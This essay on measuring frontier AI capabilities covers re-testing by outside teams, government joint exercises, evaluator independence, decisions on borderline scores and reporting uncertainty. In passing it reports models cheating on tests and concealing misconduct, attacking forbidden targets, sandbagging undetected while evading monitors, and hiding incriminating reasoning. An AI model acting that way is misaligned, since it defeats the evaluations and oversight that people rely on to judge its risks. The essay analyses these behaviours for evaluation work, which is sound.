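1. Count the empty answers, cut-off answers, crashes and missing tasks in both sets of runs, and check that both teams scored them alike. Epoch notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for its o3 and o4-mini results, because of trouble with its infrastructure.
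2. Compare the model version, provider, reasoning effort, and token and time limits. After Astra's launch, OpenAI changed GPT-5.6 Sol's published score on a test called ExploitBench from 5.5% to 11.5%. According to TNW, the higher figure reflects a reasoning level that isn't commercially available.
3. Grade each other's stored outputs. If the developer's grader passes 53 of the outside team's outputs instead of 55, grading accounts for 2 of the 9 points.
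4. Read the transcripts of the tasks where the results differ most, and look for missing files, blocked downloads and cheating.
5. Swap harnesses. If the outside team gets about 46% with the developer's harness, the harness is the likely cause.
6. If nothing turns up, run both set-ups again and compare only the new runs, since about one comparison in 20 gives a value above 1 by chance.

The developer's repeated runs help the outside team choose which transcripts to read. In the earlier example, the model never passes 34 of the tasks and passes another 40 half the time. About 35 tasks would then fail in all five of the developer's runs, and the outside team would expect the model to pass fewer than one of them in an identical set-up. If the model passed eight, those eight transcripts would be the ones to read first.

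The cause of the gap determines which score to use. Suppose the developer's harness stopped the model after 30 minutes, and the outside team's let it finish. If the model solved the additional tasks legitimately, 55% is closer to what it can do, which is what matters under the developer's safety framework. If it passed those tasks by finding solution files in the outside team's environment, the developer should go back to 46%.

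### Joint tests by government institutes

Government institutes have also tested the same models together. The Network held joint exercises in November 2024 and February 2025. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that small changes in method had a large impact on the results. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe the third exercise, which tested agents, in *International Joint Testing Exercise*.

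One part of it, led by Singapore, examined whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Two models, which the report doesn't name, attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Singapore's institute ran the main tests once for each model and language. Institutes from other countries then graded the transcripts in languages their staff knew, and two language models also graded them. Because the institutes mostly graded different transcripts, this part gives little evidence of how closely they would agree. The exception was English, where Australia, Japan and Korea checked Singapore's grades. Only France and Korea also ran variations of the test.

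One of the two grading models disagreed with the human verdict on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. In most languages, the models were more lenient than people. Human graders also disagreed with each other about identical transcripts, for instance over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Some were more willing than others to mark a case as impossible to judge.

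The report gives two figures for one model's pass rate in English, 57.1% in its chapter on Farsi and 60% in its chapter on French. Leaving out eight of the 156 tasks as impossible to judge would explain the difference, but this is only a guess.

Having teams from different countries helped in interpreting the results. Canada's team noticed that both models, especially the smaller one, seemed safer in Farsi than in English when a harmful instruction was hidden in an otherwise innocent task. The team suspected that the models were worse at following Farsi instructions, since their tools also failed more often in Farsi. If so, the apparent safety would disappear as the models improved.

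The other part of the exercise, led by the UK, came closer to re-measurement. The UK, Australia and the EU AI Office tested two open models on Cybench and on InterCode, a set of 79 hacking tasks. They first ran a common baseline with ten attempts per task, a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Each institute then varied different settings.

In the joint exercise, removing one tool or changing the prompt had no significant effect on success. But the exercise tried only two alternative prompts, on two models that struggled with Cybench, so it doesn't show that wording is generally unimportant. Princeton researchers who had studied 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs reported in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that just rewording a request could make an agent fail.

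Its statistical analysis also does not settle how closely the institutes agreed. The best-fitting model included the tokens, tools, prompts and temperature, but not which institute ran the test, so it gives no estimate of how much results vary between teams using the same settings.

The report contradicts itself about temperature. According to its statistical analysis, Model E did worse at higher temperatures and Model F was unaffected. Its key findings and UK AISI's summary swap the two models.

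The exercise also found faults that agreement between teams would not have revealed. On one InterCode task, both models failed all ten attempts. An agent could not download a file that people could open in an ordinary browser. Another team using the same environment would probably have recorded the same failures and taken them as confirmation.

Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) ran a joint evaluation of how agents handle sensitive data in ordinary use, partly because human and automated verdicts had been inconsistent in the earlier exercise.

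### What independence requires

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that outside assessments can confirm a developer's claims, bring independent methods and supply expertise. A team that depends on the developer can still supply expertise. To confirm a claim, an outside team also needs enough access to measure properly, funding that doesn't depend on the result, and the right to publish.

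An outside evaluator can have good access to a model and still rely partly on the developer's measurements. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards) and the model's raw reasoning. But cheating made METR's own measurement unreliable, so it based its conclusions partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

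Outside evaluators also often have little time. SecureBio had four business days with Astra and had to narrow its assessment. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blamed the companies' bargaining power and said the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

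An evaluator can depend on a developer without being paid by it. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, but that its work with unreleased models and its free use of computing power give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic chose for its first embedded evaluation, has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools. NPR reported that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest.

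An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a shared assessment fund, with the first money coming through the Frontier Model Forum. Evaluators' income would then depend less on any one company's approval. The money would still come from the industry, though, so their independence would depend largely on who decides how to spend it.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluation organisations, has tried to set minimum conditions in a voluntary standard called AEF-1. According to the standard, an evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, and the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. It also includes a checklist of possible conflicts of interest for evaluators to disclose.

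Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard is full of loopholes. The checklist covers only whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. That leaves out people who have just left the company, have recently consulted for it or are discussing a job there. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

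One of Bak-Coleman's examples is METR's assessment of Anthropic. An evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No". Bak-Coleman's evidence is a link to METR's own disclosures, so METR does not seem to have hidden the talks. The example still shows that an evaluator can answer the question truthfully without revealing an obvious conflict.

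Bak-Coleman also objects that the ban on control applies only to the developer under test, so a competitor could control the evaluator. OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still owns a stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it, but the stake alone would not rule Goodfire out. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that it's unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control.

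When Bak-Coleman published an earlier post about evaluators' ties to the industry, people involved in the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1, which already existed. In the evaluators' favour, Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. The field has only a few dozen organisations, so excluding everyone with a past tie could leave too few people to do the work.

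That is a reason to allow some ties, but not to leave them off the checklist. The checklist would need two more questions, one about the past four years and one about current job talks. For more serious conflicts, Bak-Coleman cites a rule used by two American heart associations, under which a panel member with a tie to a competing company may join the discussion but not vote on recommendations the tie affects. An evaluation team could similarly let such a person help with the harness but not decide which trials are invalid.

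Disclosure is less effective against bias that comes from hoping for future access. If the outside team expects to lose an invitation to test the next model by reporting 55%, it has a reason to prefer 46%, even if nobody on the team has ever worked for the developer. A legal right to test, or a contract that covers several models in advance, would address this more directly.

An outside evaluator's right to publish can also be limited. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR had an informal understanding that these teams would check only for confidential information, and it says it made no changes to its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the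 evaluation as robust formal oversight.

A developer with the right to block outside reports could test into compliance using other people's measurements. In the earlier example, a model with a true rate of 58% had a 5% chance of a false pass on 100 fresh tasks. If the developer hired three teams, each with its own tasks, and could block any report it disliked, it would have about a 14% chance of getting at least one false pass to publish. The contract should let each team publish its result, whatever it is, and limit the developer's review to confidential details and a fixed number of days.

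## Deciding when the doubt remains

Suppose the outside team's 55% came from solution files in its test environment, so the developer goes back to its own average of 46%. After five runs, the 95% interval for tasks of this kind is still about 38% to 54%. The developer has used up the re-tests its rule allows, and the release committee has to decide anyway.

If all true rates seemed equally likely beforehand, the model has about a 17% chance of being at or over the 50% limit. At that probability, the developer should add safeguards if a miss is at least about five times as bad as a false alarm.

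### The choices

The developer can treat the limit as crossed and add the safeguards, since it can remove them later but can't undo an attack that the model made possible. But if the probability that the limit has been crossed is 17%, about five out of six such decisions would be unnecessary, and customers would have legitimate requests refused.

It can treat the limit as not crossed, which is probably correct at 46%. This is reasonable if a miss would do little harm and the developer could quickly withdraw the model. But an imprecise test then favours the developer, because a wide interval makes it hard to show that the model is over the limit.

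Postponing the release makes sense only if the developer will learn something in the meantime. By the earlier arithmetic, the developer needs about 408 tasks with five runs each, which means writing 308 more. Suppose unnecessary safeguards would cost $10 million and a miss would cost $100 million. Counting only the cost of mistakes, adding safeguards now has an expected cost of 0.83 × 10, or $8.3 million, and leaving them out has one of 0.17 × 100, or $17 million. A perfect test could therefore save at most $8.3 million. If the delay and the new tasks would cost more than that, the developer should add the safeguards now.

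A developer may also postpone a release because its safeguards aren't ready. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Holding back a release doesn't protect against what the model might do inside the company, so internal use needs its own controls.

As a compromise, the developer could release the model with restrictions, giving vetted security firms full access and blocking advanced hacking requests from everyone else. Most customers would lose little, since they don't need help with advanced hacking. But the developer would then have to measure how well the restrictions work, and that measurement would also be noisy.

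Finally, the developer can base the decision on other evidence, such as an expert's attempt to break into a real system with the model's help. This may be more informative than another run of the same tasks. But if the developer can choose from enough kinds of evidence, some of it will probably favour the answer the developer wants. The developer should therefore state before the test which evidence it will consult and how much weight it will give each kind.

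### Why a reading just below the limit is weak

The 17% figure holds only if the test got as much out of the model as an attacker could. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that poor elicitation can lead evaluators to significantly misjudge what a model can do. If better prompts and tools would add two percentage points to the developer's 46%, the probability that the model is over the limit rises to about 31%. If they would add four, it rises to 50%.

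Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place dangerous abilities on a single scale and estimate an AI system's level as the highest that any test detects. In the model, tests above the system's true level never detect an ability, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

The model also has a sensitivity, r, which describes how good the tests are at detecting a given level of danger. If r is the same at every level, the chance that the tests have detected a crossing is

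1 − exp(−r × (y − y*)),

where y is the system's true level and y* is the limit. At the moment of crossing, y equals y* and the chance is zero. If r is 1, the chance is 63% once the system is one unit past the limit, and it reaches 95% only at three units. Evaluators who wait for a clear detection will therefore always be late, and less sensitive tests will make them later.

An estimate can be too high if the model cheats, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. So a developer can treat the estimate as a lower bound only after someone has checked the passing runs for cheating.

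Deliberate underperformance is harder to correct for. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could sandbag undetected when testers pushed it to evade its monitors. Clean transcripts are therefore weaker evidence that a low score reflects the model's real ability, though this doesn't mean that Astra sandbags on its own initiative.

### What the companies' frameworks provide

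OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two kinds of test. Automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores that OpenAI sets beforehand as signs that a model may have reached a dangerous level. "Deep dives" gather more evidence, for example from outside evaluators or from experts who try to get dangerous results out of the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the automated results and any other evidence. It can decide that the model has reached the dangerous level, decide that it hasn't, or ask for a deep dive.

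A deep dive is a sensible response to an unclear score, but the framework has no rule for what happens if the deep dive is unclear too. The framework also lets the group decide without a deep dive when the automated scores are below their indicative thresholds. If the developer in the example had set its threshold at 50%, the group could have accepted 46% without further testing. OpenAI could avoid this by setting indicative thresholds well below the level that worries it, but the framework doesn't require that.

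The framework accounts for some of the bias toward low scores. OpenAI treats any one elicitation attempt as a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model sandbags, the company plans either to overcome the sandbagging or to use a conservative upper bound based on results without it.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has no rule for inconclusive results. An early version included a sixfold buffer, which Anthropic dropped in 2024 because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. That uncertainty is a good objection to a precise number, but it gives a developer more reason to choose a wide buffer than to have none.

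The 2024 version replaced fixed tests with a requirement for an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. An unclear result would have counted against release, because it couldn't support such a case. The main text of version 3.4 no longer contains this requirement. Anthropic now discusses in published risk reports whether it believes it has crossed a threshold.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
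|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive result | Possible deep dive, but no rule if doubt remains | No rule |
| Margin around the limit | No number | No number |
| Repeating a test | No set number of repeats and no rule for combining them | No set number of repeats and no rule for combining them |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate, who can act without the advisory group; the board can reverse the decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case relies heavily on risks from other developers' models |

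The wording of a threshold can determine in advance how to treat some doubts. One way to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is for the company to observe or expect a doubling in the rate of AI progress, much of which is *plausibly* due to automation. The threshold can therefore be crossed even if the company is unsure that automation is the cause, as long as it observes or expects the doubling itself.

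By a rough calculation, METR's estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate leaves about a 40% chance that the true figure is 2 or more. At those odds, the rule for weighing errors implies that Anthropic should treat this part of the threshold as crossed if a miss is more than about one and a half times as bad as a false alarm. METR's estimate isn't exactly the measure the threshold uses, because Anthropic compares the current rate with the fastest earlier progress over at least three generations of models. The threshold also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Still, the estimate is an example of a borderline result that the policy has no rule for.

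Anthropic must get an external review of a risk report if it concludes that a model has crossed the same threshold and the report's public version omits important information. If it is unsure whether the model has crossed the threshold, the review is optional unless the trust requests one. It would make more sense to require a review in doubtful cases, where a second opinion is most likely to change the decision.

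Appendix 3 of the EU's Code of Practice requires valid and reproducible evaluations, but even a good test can give a borderline result. If five teams each scored 46% on the developer's tasks, the result would be reproducible, but the interval for tasks of this kind would still include 50%. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework for the Code and Californian law, but said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

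### GPT-6 Astra between August and September

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI based this on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments, and gave no scores.

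OpenAI acted before it had a firmer answer. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 18, 2026) also reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, partly because of the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

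The August 18 post also contains a rule for unresolved doubt. When the monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The Preparedness Framework has no such deadline or default for unclear capability tests.

On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level. It used the same definition as in August but had gathered more evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while using far fewer tokens. It also found and used two flaws that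 nobody had reported.

In expert-led assessments, Astra also attacked a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It combined unknown flaws to escape the browser's sandbox and run commands on the computer. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

Unlike a success rate near a limit, this evidence needs no interval, because one working attack is enough to show that a model can carry it out. A failed attempt shows much less, because a better prompt or another week might have produced a success. Expert assessments can therefore turn "cannot rule out" into "yes" much more easily than into "no". If the experts had found nothing, OpenAI might still have been in doubt in September.

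The final step also took some judgment. The definition refers to "many" critical systems, while the expert results OpenAI described cover one browser and one operating system. OpenAI also didn't explain how much the experts helped. If the determination was wrong, though, it was too cautious.

It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its framework's instructions for a Critical model, which are to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI continued some smaller-scale work on Astra under tighter controls, and on August 28 it restarted a large training run for future versions. Whether this complied depends on when the new controls met that standard. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had criticised the framework as not much of a commitment because it generally did not state how much assurance safeguards must provide.

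OpenAI then released Astra with restrictions, at first giving only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the restrictions, the model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 still got past the model's own refusals, so OpenAI also relies on classifiers and monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company warned its safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

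### METR's judgment of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had no robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. One way to reach that level is to produce a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months.

METR inferred that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

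The scores came from OpenAI, whose model METR was testing, and METR's summary doesn't identify them, so readers can't check them. If GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated on those benchmarks, its scores were probably too high, which would make METR's conclusion safer. Poor elicitation could have had the opposite effect, as could OpenAI sharing only some of the scores.

The trend is a good guide to how the next model will probably perform. But AI systems that automate research could suddenly speed up progress, and a trend based on earlier models can't rule that out.

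Evidence that a model is not far beyond other models supports the conclusion that it is below the limit only if those other models are well below the limit. If each new model is 10% better than the last, none of them is a dramatic advance, but after eight models the ability has more than doubled. An evaluator who compares each model only with its predecessor could miss the point at which a model crosses the limit.

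METR's conclusion was probably right, mainly because the limit was so high. Fully automated AI research would include projects that take people weeks or months, while METR's standard method gave a horizon of about 11 hours. The same evidence would be too weak for a model close to the limit.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misconduct in fairly obvious ways. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared these incidents, reasoning that OpenAI would probably also notice more dangerous tendencies. But METR added that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

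In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of trials without production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI considers Astra better aligned, and the result is real evidence for that view because the test recorded actions. But OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. Astra might have behaved well because it was better aligned or because it recognised the test, and the result is consistent with both explanations. METR thinks that resolving such doubts requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which evaluators usually don't get before a release.

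### Asking experts a second time

A developer may also ask its own staff whether a model has crossed a limit. Suppose it asks 20 security engineers whether the model could replace a junior colleague, and five say yes. A manager suspects that the five misunderstood the question and asks them to reconsider.

This is a selective re-test. Suppose that one in five people would change their answer if asked again, whichever answer they gave first. If the manager asks only the five who said yes, one changes to no and the yes count falls to four. If the manager asks everyone, three of the 15 who said no also change their answer, so the yes count rises to seven. The manager may be right that some people misunderstood, but those who said no could have misunderstood too.

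The developer should ask everyone the follow-up question, keep both sets of answers, and decide beforehand how many yes answers would count as crossing the threshold. Even without a second round, a survey like this is too imprecise to settle a borderline result, though it is a reason to investigate further. If five out of 20 people say yes, the 95% interval runs from about 11% to 47%, and colleagues who work together may share the same mistaken impression.

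### The dispute over precaution

Supporters of precaution argue that a missed danger can do far more harm than a delay. A few weeks' delay costs money, but nobody can reverse the harm caused by a model that helps criminals attack a hospital. They also think a result slightly below the limit deserves less trust than one slightly above it, because tests that don't draw out a model's full abilities tend to underestimate them.

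One objection to counting every unclear reading as a crossing is that the stated limit no longer determines when the developer acts. With a guard band of 10 points, the developer adds safeguards at 40%, although its framework says 50%. With only 25 tasks, the band would be about 20 points and the developer would act at 30%. If tests became imprecise enough, almost every model would count as crossing the limit, and staff would learn to ignore the result. The developer can partly answer this objection by publishing both the limit and the reading at which it will act.

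Critics also say that precaution rewards poor tests. Whether it does depends on what the tester wants. A model with a true rate of 35%, well below the limit, has about a 17% chance of an undecided reading on 100 tasks and about a 69% chance on 25 tasks, where the band is wider. If undecided readings lead to safeguards, a developer that wants to avoid the safeguards has a strong reason to run the larger test.

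Counting undecided readings as passes reverses the incentive. A model with a true rate of 65% would then escape safeguards about 17% of the time with the larger test and 69% with the smaller one, so leniency rewards a poor test when a developer wants to release its model. The critics' point applies to testers who want restrictions, such as a competitor or a campaign group, because they could create doubt by measuring badly. A minimum number of tasks and a fixed procedure would limit this.

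Precaution can also harm people other than the developer. Security teams use the same abilities as attackers to find flaws before criminals do, so an unnecessary restriction leaves some flaws unfixed. False alarms therefore do more harm than they first appear to, which is a reason to prefer restrictions that let defenders keep their access.

Competition is another reason companies give for not acting alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed it to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. In the current version, the strictest measures are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow them on its own. Anthropic argues that if careful companies paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Late in 2026,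 OpenAI proposed that all leading developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, so that cautious companies wouldn't be at a commercial disadvantage. Such a rule would reduce that disadvantage, but someone would still have to decide whether an unclear result counts as passing the threshold.

The case for precaution is stronger when the precaution is temporary. The developer can add the safeguards now, write the 308 new tasks and run all 408 five times. It then removes the safeguards if the upper end of the new interval is below 50%, and keeps them otherwise. It should set that condition and a deadline before anyone runs the new tasks, and have someone outside the release team check both.

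## Reporting the noise to those who rely on the result

Suppose the developer uses the stronger safeguards until it has tested the model on the 308 new tasks. It then has to explain to a regulator and its customers why a model that scored 46% has safeguards that its framework requires only for scores of 50% or higher. If it publishes only the 46% score, the decision looks like a mistake.

Readers also tend to take a published figure as more exact than it is. METR's chart of time horizons has become an obsession among AI researchers, Wall Street investors and industry watchers, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* In a January post for METR (2026), one of the main researchers behind the chart wrote that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

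### What the report should contain

To judge the 46%, a reader needs to know:

- The interval, and whether it is for these 100 tasks or for tasks of this kind. NIST warns that evaluators may leave this unclear.
- The number of tasks and the number of trials at each, because five runs of 100 tasks are less informative about tasks of this kind than one run of 500.
- How many trials were invalid and why, what the developer did with them, and what the reading would be under another reasonable treatment.
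- The result of every run, including the unwelcome ones.
- Who measured, and who could edit or block the report.
- What would change the reading, such as a larger token budget or a different harness.

METR's November assessment of Anthropic handles the fifth item well. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether any findings depended on the missing material. The assessment states at the start that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A table lists which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Readers still can't check the conclusions, but they know how much they are taking on trust.

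80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reported METR's best guess that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, and included METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times and a warning about the redactions. Its heading, "AI is now building AI twice as fast", had none of these qualifications.

### Standard errors and 95% intervals

Many charts have error bars that extend one standard error on either side of a score. Under the usual assumptions, these bars contain the true value about 68% of the time. Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* argues that people assume the bars almost certainly contain the true value, and recommends 95% intervals, which are about twice as wide.

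After the developer's five runs, the standard error for tasks of this kind is about 4 points. An error bar of one standard error would run from 42% to 50%, ending almost exactly at the limit. A reader who took it as the full range of plausible values would rule out a true rate of 52%, although the 95% interval extends to 54%.

Readers often compare two models by checking whether their error bars overlap. This can miss real differences when the bars show 95% intervals, as in the comparison with the outside team, and too often suggests differences that don't exist when they show standard errors. If two equally good models have equal standard errors, their one-standard-error bars will fail to overlap about 16% of the time, compared with about 0.6% for their 95% intervals. A report that compares two models should therefore give the difference between them with its own interval. Comparing one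 model with a fixed limit avoids this problem, because the reader only has to check whether the limit is inside the model's interval.

The shape of the chart also affects how people read a result. In experiments by Correll and Gleicher (2014), which Arawjo summarises, viewers of bar charts with error bars thought values inside the filled bar were likelier than values beyond its end. On a bar chart of the developer's result, 44% would seem likelier than 48%, although both are two points from the 46% reading. Viewers also treated every value inside the error bar as possible and every value outside it as impossible.

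People drew more accurate conclusions from gradient plots, where the colour fades beyond the 95% interval. Arawjo proposes a version for AI evaluations that fades through the 99% and 99.9% intervals. The developer's chart would be solid from 38% to 54%, faint by 35% and 57%, and almost blank by 32% and 60%. Arawjo gives no evidence from readers for this version, but it is similar to the design that did well in the experiments.

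### What evaluators publish now

Jo and Wilson (2025) write in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* that most evaluations report a single figure without an estimate of its uncertainty. Arawjo cites a count of 445 benchmark papers, of which only 16% included a statistical test.

Arawjo also looked at recent charts from AI companies and evaluators. When the charts had error bars, these were mostly standard errors, often without a clear label. Google DeepMind gave standard errors for a mathematics system. Scale AI's full leaderboard called its error bars a "range". METR was the only organisation Arawjo found using 95% intervals. This survey was informal, so it doesn't show how common each practice is.

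Anthropic labeled the error bars on some recent results as coming from "bootstrap sampling within problems". A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing repeatedly from the results already collected. Arawjo objects that the label doesn't distinguish a standard error from an interval. Sampling within problems may also matter, because if Anthropic resampled only the answers to each problem, the error bars would leave out the uncertainty from which problems happened to be in the test. For the developer, the range is 43% to 49% without that uncertainty and 38% to 54% with it.

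Even a clearly labelled 95% interval can leave out some sources of error, such as how the questions are worded. Jo and Wilson compared scores on original questions with scores on reworded versions, using seven open models and eight sets of tasks. In 38 of the 56 combinations, the original wording gave a systematically higher or lower score, by up to 15 percentage points. These models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters. Stronger ones may be less sensitive to wording, although the team also found some bias with GPT-4.1. An interval calculated from one wording doesn't cover this effect, so the report should list what its interval excludes.

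### Intervals, ranges, bounds and missing numbers

An interval is the best choice when a test has plenty of tasks the model can do and plenty it can't. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that hovering over the model's dot on METR's chart brings up an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence about where its ability ends. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." People can easily miss that noise because they mostly see the chart as a row of dots.

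Adding tasks helps narrow the interval. When METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR had timed people on only five of those 31 tasks and estimated the lengths of the rest, and its intervals do not account for errors in those lengths.

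A range across scoring rules is more informative when people disagree about what should count. In the earlier test of 60 tasks with cheating and crashes, the score ranged from 35% to 56% depending on the rule. Publishing all the scores shows that the problem is the choice of rule, but it also lets each reader pick a favourite. The range isn't a confidence interval, because each score has its own chance error.

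A bound is useful when a model is too capable for the test to measure precisely. METR put the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. This bound would be enough to show that the model exceeds a limit of 8 hours, but would be of very little help in judging whether it exceeds a limit of 40. The evaluator should also explain where the bound comes from, because "at least 16 hours" could mean the lower end of an interval or the point beyond which the test stops being reliable. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page with its current estimates, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, which suggests the second meaning.

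Evaluators may need bounds more often. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update from METR (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

Evaluators can also decline to give a number. METR publishes a time horizon only once it has an estimate it trusts. A copy of its page from August 2026 listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a published time horizon. This avoids publishing a bad number, but readers can't tell why the number is missing. METR might have found its data too unreliable, or it might not have had time, since it also says that it has limited capacity and skips some models. An evaluator that withholds a number should give the reason. Otherwise a developer could quietly withhold the numbers it dislikes. The developer in the example could prevent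 this by stating in its rule when it will withhold a headline figure and by publishing the results of the individual runs anyway.

### How the press reported three figures

METR (2026) published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, one for each way of treating the trials in which the model cheated. It gave intervals for two of them and said that none was a robust measurement. Five articles show what happened to this information.

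Buntz (2026) covered METR's results in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* on the day METR published them. eWeek covered them a month later in *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). Transformer and The Decoder also covered the evaluation, and a German article, *GPT-5.6 Sol schummelt*, relied on The Decoder's account.

| | 11.3 hours | 71 hours | Over 270 hours |
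|---|---|---|---|
| METR | With interval | With interval | Yes |
| Buntz | Without interval | With interval | Yes |
| eWeek | With interval | Without interval | Yes |
| Transformer | Without interval | Described without the number | Yes |
| The Decoder | Without interval | Missing | Yes |
| *GPT-5.6 Sol schummelt* | Without interval | Missing | Yes |

None of the five articles included both intervals, but all of them told readers in some form that the measurement was unreliable. They therefore conveyed METR's plain statement much better than its statistics. Transformer helpfully made clear that the fault is in the measurement by comparing it to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 when you put on boots.

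The interval for the 71-hour figure went up to 11,400 hours, and the interval for the 11.3-hour figure went down to 5 hours. Reporting only "11.3 to over 270 hours", without the intervals, understates the uncertainty.

Two articles also ranked GPT-5.6 Sol below Mythos Preview, which the data don't support. The Decoder used the heading "Messy data, but Mythos still leads", and Transformer called 11.3 hours less impressive than Mythos' result. But the interval for the 11.3-hour figure extended to 40 hours, so even under METR's standard scoring rule GPT-5.6 Sol could have been well above 16 hours. Readers who saw only 11.3 next to "at least 16" couldn't have known that.

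An evaluator should write a summary that journalists can easily copy, with the warning first, in ordinary words, and each number in the same phrase as its interval. In this case it might have written: "We could not measure this model reliably. Our usual method gives 5 to 40 hours, but other ways of treating its cheating give far higher figures."

### METR's correction of March 2026

Sometimes the number itself turns out to be wrong. On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it calculated time horizons. METR (2026) models a model's chance of completing a task as

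p = σ(β × (log h − log t)).

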